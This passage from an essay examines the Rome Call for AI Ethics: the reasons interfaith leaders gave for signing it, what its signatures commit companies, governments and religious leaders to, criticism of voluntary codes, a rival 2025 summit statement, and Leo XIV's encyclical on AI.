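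It matters which form the leaders meant, because the negative form supports privacy and impartiality well but inclusion rather poorly. Under the negative form, a bank manager who would hate to have a program refuse him a loan without explanation should not treat his customers that way. But a company that builds nothing for speakers of a small language has not obviously done anything to them. Criticising the company requires the positive form, under which people who enjoy good tools in their own language should want them for others.

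Human rights and the Golden Rule mostly support the same norms. The forged recording and the unexplained refusal are wrong by both standards. But the two can lead to different conclusions when people want different things. For example, an engineer who shares his whole life online might not mind face-recognition cameras in the staff canteen. Read literally, the Golden Rule gives him no reason not to install them, but his colleagues' right to privacy does, because it doesn't depend on his own preferences. A defender of the rule can fairly reply that the engineer should imagine being in his colleagues' place with their wishes. The engineer then has to work out which of those wishes he must respect, and a list of rights helps with that.

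The Golden Rule covers duties that rights leave out. The lonely old people whom Casalone saw talking to robots in Japan have no right to a neighbour's visit. A neighbour who follows the positive form of the rule will visit anyway, because she would want company in their place. The rule also applies directly to the person who has to act, whereas rights often need a court or regulator to enforce them. This focus on the individual makes the rule harder to apply to large companies, since it is hard to say who the "yourself" is when four hundred people have each built a small part of a system.

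Neither settles the question of war. A soldier does not want a drone to kill him, but a family under attack wants the drone shot down and may want the army to bomb its launch site.

In Casalone's terms, the Golden Rule is probably another agreement at the intermediate level. The leaders call it a teaching of faith, but they share the rule without sharing the doctrines that lead each religion to it, and an atheist can accept it too. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, told Religion News Service that nothing in the Call takes the point of view of one particular religion. In the Appeal, by contrast, religious leaders speak "on the basis of this religious faith", which a company cannot do. The Appeal gives believers a further reason for their commitment without changing the Call's basis in human rights.

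### The Asian and Baha'i speakers' reasons

The organisers published no proceedings, so the speeches are known mainly from the recording and Ciucci's article, with a few lines in press releases and news reports. Ciucci helped to organise the meeting and wants to show that the religions agree, so he had reason to choose quotations that fit together. Some of the words are available only in his Italian. The speeches at the ceremony were short because the programme gave the signers 35 minutes in total.

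Ciucci told Religion News Service that if religions sat down to discuss theology, "we will never get out of it alive". The speakers still gave their own reasons, which differ more than his article suggests.

AsiaNews' *Religions and Big Tech in Hiroshima for an ethics of artificial intelligence* identifies Yoshiharu Tomatsu, the chair of Religions for Peace Japan, as a Buddhist monk, but he spoke for his organisation and used no specifically Buddhist argument. He said the organisation's mission is to support equality and mutual respect on the basis of "common spiritual goals". AI could help that work or badly undermine it.

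Mitsuyo Niwano, a vice-president of the Buddhist organisation Rissho Kosei-kai, came closer to giving a Buddhist reason. Ciucci quotes her as saying that religions decide to work together because they respect the unique and different values of each being and move away from self-centredness. This does not fit the Golden Rule neatly, because people applying the rule start from their own wishes, while Niwano starts from other people's differences and wants the self to matter less. Her approach would handle the case of the engineer and his cameras more easily than the Appeal's.

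Two speakers spoke warmly of the technology. Shrivatsa Goswami, the Hindu representative, described AI as a great opportunity for humanity to grow and become more united. Bhai Sahib Mohinder Singh, who chairs the Sikh organisation Guru Nanak Nishkam Sewak Jatha, called technological innovation a gift of God that deserves deep gratitude. According to AFP, he also welcomed the Call as "a much-needed global moral check" and said AI should never exploit or destroy God's creation. For him, AI must be limited because the world belongs to God, a reason Weisz or Francis could also have given.

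David Rutstein, secretary general of the Baha'i International Community, began with history, saying that science without the limits of religion can produce destruction and that religion without the logic of science can turn into superstition, prejudice and conflict. No other quoted speaker put the faults of religion beside those of technology so plainly. He then asked what humanity's common ground is. Francis had named human rights in 2020, but Rutstein answered that people are connected with one another and with the environment, belong to one human family, and share their happiness, so that helping others helps oneself. On this view, a person's own interests largely coincide with those of others, whereas Niwano asks people to turn away from self-interest.

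Neither Ciucci nor AFP quotes a Shinto, Confucian or Zoroastrian speaker. It is a particular pity that they quote no Confucian, since the Appeal's version of the Golden Rule is very close to Confucius's own.

None of the speakers discussed a data centre that takes its cooling water from a river, but their reasons can be applied to one. If farmers downstream lose their crops, every reason given in Hiroshima counts against the data centre, and so does the Addendum's clause on the environment. If the water instead comes from a remote desert spring that no person uses, and only plants and animals die, Mohinder Singh's reason still applies fully, because the company is destroying God's creation. Niwano's may apply too, if "each being" includes animals. Rutstein's is weaker, since it depends partly on shared human happiness, and the Golden Rule gives little guidance unless "others" includes more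 than people.

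## What the signatures commit anyone to, and whom they represent

After the Hiroshima ceremony, an Israeli rabbi, a Sikh leader from Birmingham and the president of Microsoft had signed the same six principles. The people behind the Rome Call describe the promise in different ways, so it is hard to say what the signatories committed to.

### Three versions of the promise

Casalone's 2020 essay in La Civiltà Cattolica gave the fullest account of what signing means. He distinguished a "call" from a joint declaration, an accord or a treaty. It exists only through what its participants do together. It belongs to all of them, and nobody controls the others or has the job of enforcing it. He compared the signers to the faces of a polyhedron, all on the same level. Some may not meet the recommendations when they sign, but they publicly accept responsibility for working towards them in their own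 activities, even if that means "paying the costs".

Signing the Rome Call is similar to telling your family that you are giving up smoking. Nobody can fine you if you keep smoking, but your family may now ask how it is going.

In the Call's own text, the sponsors only "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics. On the RenAIssance Foundation's page *The call*, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. Casalone's version lies between these two in strength and is probably the fairest reading of what the organisers intended, but the signatories signed only the Call's weaker wording.

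The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* page now also requires organisations that join to make concrete commitments, promote the principles, report on their actions and give the Call visibility. The foundation wants them not to have adopted policies that conflict with the principles. This is compatible with Casalone's view that signers may still fall short. A company could join while its speech software works badly for people with strong accents and then improve it, but it could not join if it sold software designed to pick out a persecuted minority. The page does not identify anyone who checks compliance or list any penalty for breaking the commitments.

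### What a company, a government and a religious leader can each do

Suppose a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency underestimates how ill people are when they speak through an interpreter. This would be a failure of inclusion and impartiality, and probably of reliability too.

The company that makes the program can retrain it, warn the hospitals that already use it and delay the next sale. All of this costs money. In the RenAIssance Foundation's press release for the launch, *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, the organisers told industries that joining had consequences "in terms of costs".

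Unlike a company, a government can require every supplier to test for the fault. It can also refuse to buy the program for public hospitals. But Paola Pisano signed for Italy as a minister, and a minister cannot bind parliament or the next government with a voluntary text. She has since left the post.

A religious leader can't change the program or pass the law. If his community runs hospitals, he can refuse to install the program, but this is a real sacrifice because the nurses must then do the ranking themselves. If it runs no hospitals, he can still teach, speak up for the patients and press the other two to act. Casalone says that each signer undertakes, in its own role, to spread the Call and recruit more signatories. Religious leaders are well placed to do that, but it is also the least demanding part of the promise.

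The signers' equality has the drawback that none of them may inspect another's work, so the rabbi has no right to inspect Microsoft's software. Religious communities could try to act as the intermediate bodies that Casalone wanted, but signing the Call gives them no access to any stage of a technology's production.

### A bishop's objection

In May 2026 Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, told reporters that a set of ethical guidelines by itself is just "a cold code of regulations" and hard to enforce. He said technology companies in pursuit of profit "would manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it as they please", according to Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026). He asked how many charters of human rights people had written, and who had abided by them.

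Staglianò was talking about codes in general, and the report does not mention him naming the Rome Call. But his criticism can fairly be applied to the Call, which is voluntary, appeals to a charter of human rights, and has been signed by large technology companies.

His remedy is a change of heart, in which people recognise the earth as a gift and one another as children of God. He had some papal support. In September 2025 Leo XIV, who had succeeded Francis that year, had told Staglianò's academy that ethics alone was not enough for AI, and that ethical action needs an account of what a human being is. Casalone had left that question open so that people of different beliefs could agree on norms.

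I think the diagnosis is much stronger than the remedy.

Nobody can enforce a change of heart either, and a Buddhist abbot or an atheist chief executive could not accept it in those terms. Staglianò's academy has launched an observatory on digital technology and the environment. One of the observatory's organisers said the aim is to build ties with companies that already show "a certain sensitivity", but these are not the companies Staglianò was worried about.

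A better answer to him is that the Call does not rely on goodwill alone. It describes legal regulation as indispensable "in some cases" and seeks new forms of regulation for high-risk technologies such as facial recognition. It also proposes considering a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic behind an algorithm's decision and the purpose it serves. The wording is cautious, but it treats the principles as a basis for law. The Holy See Mission to the UN (2025) used them this way when it told other states that they had a responsibility to regulate AI and that regulation needs common ethical principles, then cited the Call. Lawmakers can use a code even if companies bypass it, although it is unclear whether any law has drawn its content from the Call.

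Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy for Life's president, defended the Call a week after Staglianò spoke, though not in reply to him. According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026), he told a conference in Rome that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today", because AI cannot decide by itself what is right or what deserves protection. Staglianò could accept this as evidence that the Call identified the right problem and still say that nobody obeys it.

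### Which companies signed, and whether they changed

When Salesforce joined in October 2025, the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* listed Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as earlier signers. Ciucci counts several dozen digital companies and more than two hundred universities in all. Neither the foundation nor Ciucci names OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as a signer, and no one from those three companies appears in the foundation's *Endorsers of the Rome Call*, a list of individuals who are mostly academics. The three companies appear not to have signed, which leaves a large gap among the signers of a call about AI.

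Microsoft's signature covers part of the gap, since it has built OpenAI's models into its products and the principle of responsibility applies to those who deploy AI as well as those who design it. Companies can also deal with the Vatican without signing anything. Hedges (2026) notes in *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the launch of Leo's encyclical on AI.

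No published case has come to light in which a company delayed a product, refused a contract or did something similar and gave the Call as a reason. Such a case would be evidence that signing changed the company's conduct. IBM points out that the six principles also appear in its own Principles for Trust and Transparency, so its signature confirmed a policy it already professed. The lack of published cases does not prove that the Call had no effect, because companies seldom explain why they dropped a project. But the foundation asks its signers to report what they have done, and it would benefit greatly from a good example.

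### Does the Call represent most people on Earth?

In its release on the Hiroshima meeting, the Holy See Press Office said that leaders of all the major religions had signed the Call, and that this made its platform "representative of most people on the planet". It cited a Pew Research Center figure that 85 per cent of the world's people identify with a religious tradition.

Even if the figure is exactly right, the people the signers represent would have to include about 59 percent of all religious people to account for half of humanity, and the release gives no reason to think they do.

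A leader's signature does not commit a whole tradition. Catholicism is the most centralised of the religions involved, yet Paglia signed only for the Academy. The organisers presented the Call to other religions as an open text and not a Catholic one, so they cannot simply count all the world's Catholics as represented. It is harder still to treat the other signatories as representing their whole religions. Weisz sat on the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, whose rulings do not bind a Reform congregation in Chicago. Hinduism has no central office that could have authorised Shrivatsa Goswami to sign for it.

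Even the signature of a tradition's highest authority doesn't show what its members think. Pew's 85 per cent figure counts people by religion, not by their opinion of AI. It includes people who have never heard of the Call and people who sell face-recognition cameras to the police. They might well agree with the six principles, which are general enough to win support in almost any poll, but that would not make the signers their representatives.

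In his abstract, Ciucci is more careful than the press release. He writes that the meetings showed the ability of religions, "or at least some of their leaders", to work together for humanity. But elsewhere in the article he says that the leaders of all the world's religions have signed. The qualified version is accurate, and it is enough for Casalone's argument, since he needed only to show that serious believers from very different traditions could accept the same norms.

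### The Rome Summit of October 2025

Ciucci finds that almost all continuing joint religious work on AI ethics has followed from the Rome and Hiroshima meetings. He admits that this may surprise or even worry people, but he is reassured by how quickly and unanimously the invited leaders accepted. Their speed is less impressive because the text requires so little of most of them.

His own survey contains some exceptions. The Templeton Foundation produced a podcast with nine experts from different religions. A commission on AI, faith and civil society met in London and Abu Dhabi in 2023 and 2024, though with support from the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which had already signed the Call. In Britain in the summer of 2025, representatives of the three monotheistic religions discussed how language models affect religions that depend heavily on the spoken and written word.

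The largest exception is the Rome Summit on AI Ethics, where Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement on 22 October 2025. The American Security Foundation hosted the summit, according to Christian Daily's *AI must remain under human control*. The National Association of Evangelicals, whose president took part, mistakenly says the participants signed "the Rome Call for AI Ethics". They signed a different text with five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good.

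Ciucci objects that, at the end of the statement, the signers set themselves against "technical and material voices", base human dignity on religious traditions without including human rights, worry about religious freedom, and call themselves "essential judges" of AI's goodness. He sees this as showing distrust of the modern world and claiming moral superiority instead of entering a dialogue between equals.

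He is wrong about human rights. The passage he quotes says that "from our dignity, we derive rights", and the excerpts in Christian Daily refer to fundamental rights, the Universal Declaration and the Rome Call itself. The signers differ from the Call's drafters in explaining where rights come from. They say that people have dignity because their Creator formed them in his image, whereas the drafters left the source open. That religious claim would make it hard for a secular company to sign their text, though it could easily sign the Call.

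Ciucci's description of the tone is more accurate. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) quotes one person at the summit calling the rise of AI "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom". But judging a technology is not clearly worse than joining its makers as an equal, since someone has to say when a signer falls short. The statement's signers asked for independent evaluation of AI systems, which the Call does not ask for.

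They were also more specific. They opposed developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until people agree that it is safe and controllable and that the public wants it. They also rejected AI systems that replace friends, romantic partners or religious authorities (quoted in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology*, 2025). Unlike the Call, that rule would stop the companion robots Casalone saw in Japan from replacing human company.

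This complicates Ciucci's defence of cooperating without prior agreement on foundations, which he calls the way out of a "methodological trap". The summit's signers shared a foundation, and it seems to have helped them say more. But it also meant a narrower group, and none of the signers Christian Daily names is Muslim, Buddhist or Hindu. Ciucci's method is better for bringing in many religions and companies, but it produces vaguer promises.

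He also defends the tone of the earlier meetings. He argues that people abandon an ethics that comes from fear as soon as they can, like bitter medicine, while one that comes from wonder gives them a road to follow as well as guardrails, which he grants are necessary. The contrast is appealing, but it offers little help with a company that admires the ethics and still cuts corners to save money. Casalone's phrase about paying the costs is more useful in that case.

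Joint work no longer depends so heavily on the Vatican. According to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, many of the same people met again in Athens in 2026 and launched Moral Compass, a project whose work will include developing tools to measure how well AI systems fit ethical and religious values. If the tools work, they could provide some of the checking that the Rome Call lacks.

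### Leo XIV's encyclical

On 25 May 2026, the Vatican published Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Its introduction does not mention the Rome Call, though Pegoraro linked the two that afternoon. Leo lists "faith communities" among those who share responsibility for the common good. Interfaith America's *5 Ways Pope Leo Draws on Pluralism in His First Encyclical* also points to a passage on interreligious dialogue and the "Spirit of Assisi", a phrase that goes back to John Paul II's 1986 prayer for peace with other religious leaders.

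Leo opens with the Tower of Babel, the image that Weisz had urged the Church to use less, but he pairs it with the story of Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section. He presents a choice between these two ways of building. Both stories come from scriptures that Jews and Christians share. Nehemiah's story resembles Casalone's idea that each signer acts in its own role. But Nehemiah also inspected the ruins, coordinated the families and dealt with opponents, and the Call does not assign anyone a comparable role.

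Leo partly agrees with each side in the dispute over codes. He says that "adequate regulatory tools" are necessary to curb technological power, which now lies mainly with private companies that have more resources than many governments. He also says, as Staglianò had expected, that the problem goes beyond regulation. His chapter on foundations begins with the human person as the image of the Triune God and goes on to the "supreme value" of human rights. Jews and Muslims reject the doctrine of the Trinity, but they can defend those rights alongside him for their own reasons.
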